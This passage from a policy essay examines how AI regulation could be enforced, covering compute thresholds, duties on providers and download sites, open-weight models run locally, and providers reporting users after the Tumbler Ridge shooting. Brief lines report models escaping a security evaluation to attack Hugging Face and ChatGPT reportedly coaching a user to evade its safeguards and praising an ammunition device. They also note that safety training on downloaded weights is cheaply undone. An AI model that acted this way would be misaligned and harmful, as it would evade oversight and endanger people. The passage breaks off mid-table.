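A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the number needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁵, which would take about 4,000 chips three months. The new model would be far below the American threshold and only slightly above the European one. Distillation can reduce the number of operations further, because the smaller model learns much of its behaviour from a larger one. New York's original provision on distilled models would have covered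 some of these cases.

Developers can also improve a model's performance after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these improvements "non-model gains" and distinguishes three main types.

- **Inference gains** come from using more computing power on each question. One such technique let Qwen3-4B, a very small model, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
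- **Systems gains** come from the tools and software around a model. In 2024, Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.
- **Asset gains** come from resources that the model's developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute.

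Improving an agent's harness costs much less than training a new model, and once someone has worked out how to build a good one, others can copy it freely. This matters particularly for delegation. A business may start trusting an agent with its purchasing because the agent has better tools and makes fewer mistakes, even though the underlying model and its training compute haven't changed.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model still limits what better tools can achieve, and that the most impressive demonstrations mostly used models at or near the frontier. A training threshold is therefore still useful for finding the models most likely to have unprecedented abilities, but it is a much weaker guide to what people can do with the models they already have.

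Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the operations used to generate artificial training data, or those used in a failed run. If a future model keeps learning while customers use it, every operation might count as training. A company just below the threshold would have reason to choose the most favourable answer. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this with the way many people split large bank transactions into several of less than $10,000 to avoid American reporting rules.

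### Updating the thresholds or measuring ability

One reply is that lawmakers can change the thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds without new legislation as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. California's process is slower because the legislature has to pass any changes, which the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year starting by January 2027. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power before passing the bill.

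Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms and chips into account, but could only raise them. Raising them would solve the problem of too many harmless models crossing the thresholds. If cheaper training made smaller models dangerous, however, the official would have to ask Congress for a new law.

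Another possibility is to base the threshold on what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal agency develop such a threshold and update it regularly. A capability threshold would be fairer to developers of large but harmless models, and it would cover small models with dangerous abilities.

But regulators need to know which models to test before they have tested them. Belfield notes that people often discover a model's abilities only after its developer has trained or even released it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would reward companies for not looking for them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the number of users and the money spent predict a model's performance less well than training compute does, and that many alternatives to compute can be measured only after release.

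*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) offers a reasonable compromise: use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then use tests of those models to decide what their developers must do. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly describes compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best tools available.

Even a perfect measure of ability, though, would be the wrong trigger for a limit on delegation. A bank doesn't need a frontier model to reject loan applications automatically, only one good enough for the bank to trust. Models well behind the frontier keep reaching that point for more ordinary tasks.

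### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build frontier models instead of the models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

They argue that such a trigger would go out of date more slowly, because the leading companies change less often than their models. It would also be easier to apply, because the law would not have to define a "new model" when developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models. The law could instead require each company to report regularly on everything it is developing. It could also cover dangers that don't depend on any particular model, such as an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems. American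 law already regulates many banks and insurers at the company level.

A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could deal with this, since banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control. Attempts to do this would also be fairly obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

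The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the spending line. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest that society might then need strict rules on using and possessing powerful models, but warn that such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Goemans and colleagues add that regulating companies works poorly when many parties share responsibility, and that licensing requirements could favour established firms.

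A company trigger would suit one part of a delegation limit quite well. If a few providers supply most of the agents that people use, the law could identify those providers more easily by revenue or number of customers than by model size. Research spending would be a less suitable measure, because a company can sell an agent built on someone else's model to millions of people while doing little research itself.

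### When small acts add up

The American laws were written for rare disasters. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds and also requires a single incident.

Exempting small actors is safe when only large actors can cause a catastrophe. If only five companies have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, a law that binds those five covers the whole danger, even if it exempts a thousand start-ups with weaker models. The California legislature found, however, that smaller companies' models could pose a catastrophic risk in future and might then require further legislation.

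Delegation could also cause harm through many small losses. If automated systems wrongly denied a million people benefits worth $2,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would be large enough to fall under SB 53. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would be even harder to trace to one event. Goemans and colleagues describe a related problem, "diffusion effects", in which many people use AI systems that interact, and the combined result can be impossible to predict by testing one model.

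An exemption for small firms can leave out most of the decisions that firms delegate to AI. Suppose a country has a million small firms that each delegate 10 decisions a day to AI, and 100 large firms that each delegate 50,000. Exempting the small firms would leave out 10 million of the 15 million daily decisions.

| | Number of firms | Delegated decisions per firm per day | Total per day | Share of total |
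|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 million | 67% |
| Large firms | 100 | 50,000 | 5 million | 33% |

A law that exempts small firms would leave out two thirds of all delegation. An inspector would naturally start with the large firms, because each delegates 5,000 times as much as each small one, but even a complete ban on delegation by large firms would reduce the total by only a third.

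The result depends on the assumed numbers. If the small firms delegated only two decisions a day, they would account for 2 million out of 7 million, or 29 per cent, and the exemption would do much less damage. Nobody has good figures for how delegation is distributed. Anthropic's and Stein's studies measured tool calls and software downloads, which can't be added up by size of firm.

Decisions also differ in importance. Refusing someone a mortgage matters more than reordering flour. If each decision by a large firm matters ten times as much as one by a small firm, large firms account for five sixths of the total effect, and exempting small firms looks sensible again. Whether to weight decisions this way depends on the reason for the limit. Someone worried about unfair treatment of individuals should give more weight to banks, employers and ministries, but to someone worried that society will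 stop needing people's work and judgement, a million shops that no longer need a manager may matter more than any one bank.

An exemption can also change how firms behave. A large firm that is barred from delegating 50,000 decisions a day to AI could hire 50 independent contractors who each use AI to make 1,000. If the law exempts anyone who makes fewer than 2,000 a day, every contractor is exempt. Tests for common control would not help, since the contractors really are separate companies. Small firms might also grow at the expense of large ones because they could automate more freely, and a larger share of decisions would then fall outside the law.

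### Putting the duty on the product

Governments face a similar problem with car exhaust. One solution is to make manufacturers meet an emissions standard for every car they sell, regardless of how many cars the buyer owns.

A product duty on AI providers could work the same way. The law might require any agent that can dismiss staff or refuse credit to get a person's approval before doing either. Each provider would build this step into its product once, for all its customers. The limit would still apply to small firms, but they would have nothing to register or report, and no inspector would visit them.

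In the example above, such a duty could apply to all 15 million decisions if every firm used a covered provider and every decision required approval. If a fifth of the small firms switched to exempt providers, the duty would miss 2 million decisions, or 13 per cent of the total, compared with 67 per cent under an exemption for small users. People may still approve whatever the agent proposes, but under an exemption for small users, the agent would not have to ask those users at all.

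A duty that depends on the user's size would also require providers to find out which customers are small. They would need the same identity checks and shared records as for enforcing a weekly cap on agent time. An exemption meant to protect small users' privacy would therefore require providers to collect more information about them.

The exemption for small providers needs more care, because customers who dislike the approval step could switch to small providers if those providers can sell agents without it. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting small providers only from expensive duties such as audits. SB 53 already takes a similar approach, requiring smaller frontier developers to report serious incidents but not to publish a safety framework. An approval step should be much cheaper than an audit, especially if a large model provider supplies it ready-made to the companies that build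 on its models.

This would still weaken the claim that regulators need to deal with only a few firms, because the duty would also have to bind the software companies that write their own harnesses. There could be thousands of these companies, far fewer than a million users but far more than the five to ten developers Belfield had in mind.

The exemption for small models makes little sense here, because a product built on a small model may be used to dismiss someone or refuse them credit as easily as one built on a large model. Some laws already apply based on use instead of size. The Center for Data Innovation points to rules on automated decisions in Colorado and California, which cover how people use a system and not how its developer trained it. A university could still train and study any model it liked, as long as it did not use the model to decide which students to admit.

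Product duties would not replace regulation of large users. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot and should not do it alone. For example, a banking inspector can check whether loan officers read what they approve, which a provider cannot do by adding a product feature. The two methods complement each other fairly well, because inspectors can concentrate on the hundred large firms while the product's design limits what the million small ones can delegate.

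The hardest choice is which actions should need approval. If the law covers even routine actions such as ordering flour, it will annoy a million shopkeepers, who will learn to click "approve" without reading. If it covers only serious actions such as dismissals and refusals of credit, it exempts small acts, and the same arithmetic applies again. If 95 per cent of the small firms' 10 million decisions a day are too minor to need approval, 9.5 million a day would remain outside the limit. This is acceptable if the purpose is to protect people from unfair treatment by machines, but a serious failure if the purpose is to keep people making most of the decisions in the economy.

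## Open-weight models and local use

An approval step works only if someone builds it into the product. If a shopkeeper downloads an open-weight model and sets up an agent on their own computer, there is no provider the law can require to do this.

### How a downloaded model escapes enforcement

A closed provider can log requests, restrict an agent's tools and close accounts because everything passes through its servers. It can also fix a fault in the model for all its customers at once.

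A person can download a model from a site such as Hugging Face, usually without an identity check, and run it with a free program such as Ollama or LM Studio. Gomes points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that these programs separate the use of AI from the cloud and its monitoring. The prompts and answers stay on the user's machine, so the developer has no log to search or hand over.

The developer cannot undo the release. If it removes the weights from its website, other people still have their copies and can pass them on. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes.

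Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and people who hold the weights can often reverse that training cheaply. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested two leading open models on hacking tasks and found that safeguards barely interfered.

A limit on delegation is even easier to escape than a limit on dangerous requests. The approval step is normally part of the harness, the software around the model, and a downloaded model comes without a harness. The user can therefore run the model in a harness that has no approval step, without having to remove a safeguard.

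Ansari rates how well various controls withstand someone retraining a model, and finds that retraining defeats controls inside the model, but those on outside platforms may still work. For example, a bank that requires a fingerprint for payments above £10,000 will require it whether the customer's agent runs in a data centre or on a computer in their shop.

Many people who use open-weight models don't run them locally. They can pay a company to run the model, or rent chips and run it themselves.

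| Where the open model runs | Who can see the prompts | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
| On a hosting service that sells access to the model | The service | The service |
| On chips the user rents | Normally only the user | The cloud host, by suspending the account |
| On the user's own hardware | Only the user | Nobody |

A hosting service is in much the same position as a closed provider, and the law could give it the same duties. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recommends something similar for reports of AI accidents. Because open weights make it harder for developers to observe these incidents, the paper recommends that reporting cover the whole supply chain through which people deploy a model. Only the use described in the last row of the table is fully beyond the reach of enforcement through providers.

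### How far behind the closed models they are

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and include Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes the political row that followed. Western companies release open-weight models too. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in late October (The Next Web), and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December (The Rundown AI).

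Some of these models are good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, though it caused a sensation in January 2025.

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. The difference in score was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its other estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with unpublished questions.

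| What the researchers tested | Months behind | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 | Mid-2026 | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks on a network | Almost 7 | Mid-2026 | AISI |
| Hacking ability, combined index | 6 to 7 | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
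| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | After January 2025 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | After January 2025 | *How far behind are open models?* |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The measured gap can also depend heavily on the choice of test. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

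Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones show no clear trend. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

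### What hardware they need

A model's size largely determines who can run it. To use a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold all its parameters, the numbers learned in training, in fast memory. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can round the numbers off to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the memory needed is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

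A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, and one with 30 billion takes up 15 gigabytes. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters. Tunguz, a technology investor, gives the sizes of two larger models, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. The table assumes Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each and often come eight to a server.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware |
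|---|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 30 billion | 15 GB | A good gaming computer |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | One server with eight H100s |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | Two such servers, with little to spare |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

Besides its weights, a model needs some memory for the text it is processing. At $2 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs $16 an hour to rent, or about $140,000 a year. A bank can easily afford that but a corner shop cannot, so only larger organisations can run the largest open models themselves. A shop that wants to use one will normally go through a hosting service.

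Small models are improving quickly, however. In August 2025, Epoch found that models able to run on a home graphics card matched the best closed models from a year or less before. According to a copy of Epoch's text at Longterm Wiki, a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models of up to 40 billion parameters, which trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months on several benchmarks. Epoch cautions that the real lag may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

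If these delays continue, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January 2027 will reach the largest open models between about May and November 2027, and home computers by about January 2028. The estimate for home computers is more than a year old, and the pattern may not hold.

The shopkeeper's agent reads and writes a million tokens a day, or about 12 a second on average. A good gaming graphics card can run a 30-billion-parameter model faster than that. The shop could therefore automate its ordering on a computer that costs less than a shop assistant's monthly wage in some countries, if the small model is good enough and someone can set it up.

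### Evidence that people are switching

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. It attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell access to closed models through other people's accounts.

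This is good evidence that attackers use models outside their developers' control, but much weaker evidence that restrictions led them to do so, since they may prefer cheap models. Provider enforcement can also fail without open weights, as the mention of resellers shows, when a provider checks one customer and a different person sends the prompts. The NCSC added that the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities.

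Restrictions have at least changed what companies advertise. After the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the defence contractor Palantir advised customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate", and a Japanese laboratory promoted a model "without the risk of export controls" (Lawfare). The government soon reversed the restriction, but Lawfare's article predicts that the loss of trust will last. Neither announcement shows how many customers switched.

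Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner. They suspected or had evidence that staff in 69 per cent of their organisations were using prohibited public AI tools. Most of these tools presumably ran on ordinary provider accounts, so the survey shows how widely staff can ignore a company's ban, with or without open-weight models.

The share of all AI use that depends on open-weight models appears to be unknown. The available figures cover only parts of the market and mostly count Chinese models, which are often but not always open.

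- **Downloads.** Hugging Face's chief executive says that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on the site over the past year, according to *The Open-Weight Advantage*. But a person might download a model and never run it, while a hosting company might download it once and serve a million people.
- **Requests through routing services.** These services forward a customer's requests to a choice of models. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, from an investment firm, says that Chinese laboratories' share of such traffic rose from about 2 per cent to about 61 per cent. Customers of routing services choose models request by request and probably care more about price than most people do.

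Almost all the routed traffic must run on somebody's servers, since a person running a model on their own computer doesn't need a router. If the investor's figure is even roughly right, legal duties on hosting services could cover a great deal of open-weight use. No comparable figure exists for use on private hardware, which is hard to count and to regulate because it doesn't go through a provider.

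### The argument that chokepoints therefore fail

Lee Alexander's *The efficiency shock in AI governance* (2026) argues that capable open-weight models have made control through computing chokepoints partly obsolete. In Ansari's summary, such control depends on a bottleneck, and people can now run good models without going through a few cloud companies. Rules that bind only the largest hosts will leave the open-weight part of the market ungoverned. Just Security makes a similar point about American policy towards China, noting that the spread of Chinese models is much harder to contain than shipments of chips.

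Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions can reduce oversight. Capable open models are already available, people can copy them across borders, and no single country can contain them. If governments restrict access without offering an acceptable alternative, some users will move to informal channels, foreign providers or smuggled hardware. Authorities will then be able to audit almost none of those users' activity, whereas before they could audit at least part of it.

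Gomes adds that restricting open weights addresses only part of the danger. Many closed providers let customers retrain a model for special purposes, and researchers have used that service to weaken safeguards. The retraining takes so little computing power that it falls far below any legal threshold.

The logic is sound, but the evidence for displacement is weak. Gomes cites chip smuggling and the growth of Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Smugglers are responding to export controls on hardware, and open models would probably have become popular even without restrictions, because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

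Gomes proposes building enforcement into the chips, using meters and renewable licences much like those Ansari considers years away. Even once such chips were widespread, the proposal would do little about delegation, because its starting rules deliberately avoid restricting how people deploy models.

Defenders of chokepoints have four plausible replies. Each applies differently to catastrophic misuse, where one person can do enormous damage, and to gradual delegation, where the harm comes from millions of small decisions.

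### Rented computing power

Someone who downloads a model still has to run it, and running models for a whole economy takes a vast number of chips. Leicht notes in *Cut Off* that leading developers repeatedly run short of computing power and reduce what they offer, and that the number of tokens required would be "staggering" if AI systems did as much work as people. Most of that work would have to run in large data centres, whoever made the models.

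Local use also faces practical obstacles. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) distinguishes between a model that is available and one that people can use, which also takes hardware, a convenient interface and some skill. Lawfare calls open weights "useless" without a much more expensive collection of other components.

This reply is weak for catastrophic misuse, because an attack may need very little computing power. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt limited to 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model completed the attack, but almost any attacker could afford to try.

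In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) estimated the computing power needed for a range of online harms, including disinformation networks, sexual extortion and fraud with cloned voices, and found that nearly all of the campaigns could run easily on consumer hardware. Puri simulated the resources required and did not test whether the campaigns would succeed, and none of the examples is a catastrophe on its own. Still, the estimates suggest that a shortage of chips is unlikely to hold back a determined criminal. Matias and Zhang also mention researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that local models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

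The reply is much stronger for delegation. A company that replaces 5,000 clerks with agents will need far more computing power than a gaming card provides, and will probably also want support and a contract. If it buys a finished product built on an open model, the seller can include the approval step.

The shop is the difficult case because the AI it needs can run on one computer. Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper quickly. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A chip shortage may slow the replacement of skilled staff by AI for years without slowing the use of AI to order flour. The main obstacle for small users is setting up a local agent, and a software company could remove it by selling a package that installs itself. The law could at least be enforced against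 that company.

### The value of a few months

The delay before open-weight models match closed ones can be very useful against misuse. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time. Defenders with the best closed models can look for and fix weaknesses before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards.

The delay's usefulness depends on how quickly defenders act. In October 2026, Epoch reported an experiment with GLM-5.3 and the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A six-month warning helps a company that updates its software in a week, but not one that takes a year. The warning also helps only with dangers that someone can prepare for. A browser flaw disappears once everyone has installed the fix, but many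 kinds of fraud have no equivalent fix.

A delay of a few months does very little to prevent the gradual delegation of decisions to AI. Suppose a law is meant to keep humans in charge of lending decisions for at least ten years. If an uncontrolled open agent becomes good enough to make those decisions four months after a closed one, the delay covers four of the 120 months, or about 3 per cent. Even the 12-month delay before the ability reaches a home computer covers only 10 per cent of the period.

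A firm that uses open-weight models to avoid the rule is always several months behind the newest models, and its competitors may be unwilling to accept that lag. The lag deters evasion only where people need the best model available. Programmers might well put up with an approval step to get the newest model, but a shop that reorders stock would hardly notice the difference, and neither would many offices with routine work.

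### Duties on release and download sites

Regulators could also act before a model becomes available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which the decision to release a model's weights depends on its demonstrated safety and specific risks. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* likewise recommends stricter conditions for more advanced models, and suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users for approved purposes.

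American policy has moved in the other direction. The US export rule of January 2025 covered model weights but excluded any that the developer had published, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an online essay with the same title as Gomes's paper. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing small technology companies.

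Release duties fit catastrophic misuse fairly well, because only a few new models each year are likely to have unprecedented abilities, and a test before release is the last chance to find them. The trigger would have to be chosen carefully, since a threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. Epoch estimates that the open model Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below even the European threshold. Yet it scores slightly higher on Epoch's index than Grok 4, a closed model that may have used more than 80 times as much compute. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative.

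The developers' location is a bigger problem. An American or British law can bind Mistral's or Amazon's business in its own market, but the leading open models come from China, and a model released in one country can be downloaded in others. Verified access has a similar weakness, because a single approved user could leak the file. If 1,000 users each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent.

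A legal duty on download sites would also cover foreign models. It could require a site such as Hugging Face to remove weights that fail a safety test, or to check the identity of people who download the most dangerous ones. The site could not closely examine all two million of its models, but it could start with the few dozen largest or most popular.

If the main sites removed a model, people would still share copies elsewhere, as they did with music after the Grokster judgment. File size is only a small obstacle. On a home connection of 100 megabits a second, a 15-gigabyte model takes 20 minutes to download, and Kimi K3, at 1,400 gigabytes, takes about 31 hours. Removal would deter casual users and respectable companies far more than the criminals the rule is meant to stop.

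Gradual delegation presents almost the opposite problem. Most shops and offices would obey a rule against using an unlawful model, so requiring download sites to remove such models could change how these businesses behave. But it is hard to say which models the sites should remove, because any reasonably capable model can order flour or reject a loan application, and the weights contain no approval step to inspect. A regulator would have to suppress nearly every useful open model, including those that people have already downloaded. Regulating the finished agents that companies sell would make more sense.

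### Living with some leakage

Most rules work without perfect compliance. A speed limit saves lives even though many drivers break it, and a limit on delegation could succeed in the same way.

It is hard to accept much evasion of a rule against catastrophic misuse. If 1,000 people would try to use a model for mass murder and the rule stops 99 per cent of them, ten remain. The rule still greatly reduces the danger, but those ten may turn to open-weight models, because they have the strongest reason to look for a way round it.

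A limit on delegation can work despite more local use, because the harm depends on the total number of decisions delegated. In the earlier example, small firms delegate 10 million decisions a day and large firms 5 million. If a tenth of the small firms' decisions moved to local agents without approval steps, the duty would not cover 1 million of the 15 million decisions, or about 7 per cent. Local use by large firms matters less, because inspectors can visit them wherever their models run.

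The danger is that more firms switch to local models, because firms that automate freely may undercut those that wait for a person's approval. Each firm that switches puts more pressure on the rest. If the local share of small firms' decisions started at 10% and doubled every year, it would reach 80% after three years, and more than half of all delegated decisions would then fall outside the duty. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about competition would have come true despite the law. Regulators could watch for this with anonymous business surveys, and would need to notice it early.

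### What restricting open release would cost

A legislature could reduce the leakage by discouraging open models in general, but these models have many legitimate uses. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers who speak minority languages can adapt them. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Gomes argues that small open models are one of the few ways for countries without large data centres to build AI systems that foreign companies don't control.

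Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's models broke out of a security evaluation in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive saying that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has far more expertise than a typical hospital.

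Because of these benefits, *Responsibility follows control* requires extraordinary evidence before anyone blocks a release, though it accepts that a developer cannot withdraw published weights. It would allow a release to be blocked only when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Gradual delegation would be unlikely to meet that standard, because it is slow and product rules can cover much of it.

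Open models also limit the power of the large providers, which matters especially under chokepoint enforcement. A closed provider can raise its prices, read its customers' prompts, change a model they depend on or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Customers who can run an open model can switch to it. In AISI's tests, the open models were much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability, and nobody can change or retire a model that a customer has already downloaded. Microsoft (2026) similarly argues in an open letter that open weights encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Microsoft also rents out computing power for running these models, so it has an interest in their success.

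A law that made open models scarce would give the few remaining providers new power over what their customers may do and less reason to treat those customers well. A business would find it much harder to leave a provider that wrongly refused it or reported it to the authorities without good cause.

Open weights only partly protect users from control by a few providers. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) doubt that open weights bring as much democracy, innovation and accountability as enthusiasts claim. Few shopkeepers will ever set up a model themselves, and those who use a hosting service still depend on a provider. But they benefit indirectly if many companies can offer the same model, because no single company can then set the terms for everyone.

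## When providers watch users and report them

Few people have a reason to run a model themselves, so most conversations with AI will keep passing through a company's servers. A provider must watch its users to report them, so reporting duties are the hardest case for the claim that enforcing rules through a few providers intrudes less than state monitoring. AI companies already report child abuse material and threats of violence, and their record gives some idea of how a duty to report delegation would work.

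### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who over several days had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some of them thought she might commit real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided not to because they did not think her messages met OpenAI's rule at the time, which required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company banned the account but did not tell anyone outside the company.

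Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

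The software worked in this case, and the failure came later, when people had to decide what the messages meant. Even in hindsight, their decision is hard to judge, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts its staff reviewed that year or how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. It is also uncertain whether a call to the police eight months earlier would have prevented the attack.

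The ban may even have made her harder to watch, because OpenAI did not connect the new account with the old one. Other companies had separate information about her. On the gaming platform Roblox, she had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall.

### The letter to Ottawa and the lawsuits

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, to explain why OpenAI had not called the police and what had changed. Several months before the letter, OpenAI had made its criteria for referring accounts more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a conversation. Experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred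 the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI also promised to get better at recognising banned users who return, and to set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, as the ministers had asked. No law required any of this. Ministers who are publicly angry with a provider can evidently influence how it reports people without passing a law, much as American officials influenced banks during Operation Choke Point.

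In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, 2026).

Victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in California for negligence. In September, students and school staff filed another 30 suits, bringing the total to 37 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Premier Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*), and British Columbia has since sued as well. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia because they concerned the province's police, schools, gun laws and mental health services (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss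 Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

On 3 December 2026 the judge ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, but held back those about weapons and explosives for now. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what electronic services may disclose about their users' messages. The judge found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge did not rule that the Act does not apply, but if other courts did, chatbot users would lose one of the main American protections for private messages.

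The lawsuits give every provider a reason to report more people. A provider may face dozens of claims if it fails to report a future killer, but it will probably never be sued for reporting a harmless user. Banks respond to a similar imbalance by filing too many suspicious activity reports.

The magazine Mother Jones reported that, in the conversations, ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If the report is right, OpenAI could have made her less dangerous by fixing its own system, without reporting anyone.

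### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company now handles signs of violence. The process has four steps.

| Step | Who or what does it | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
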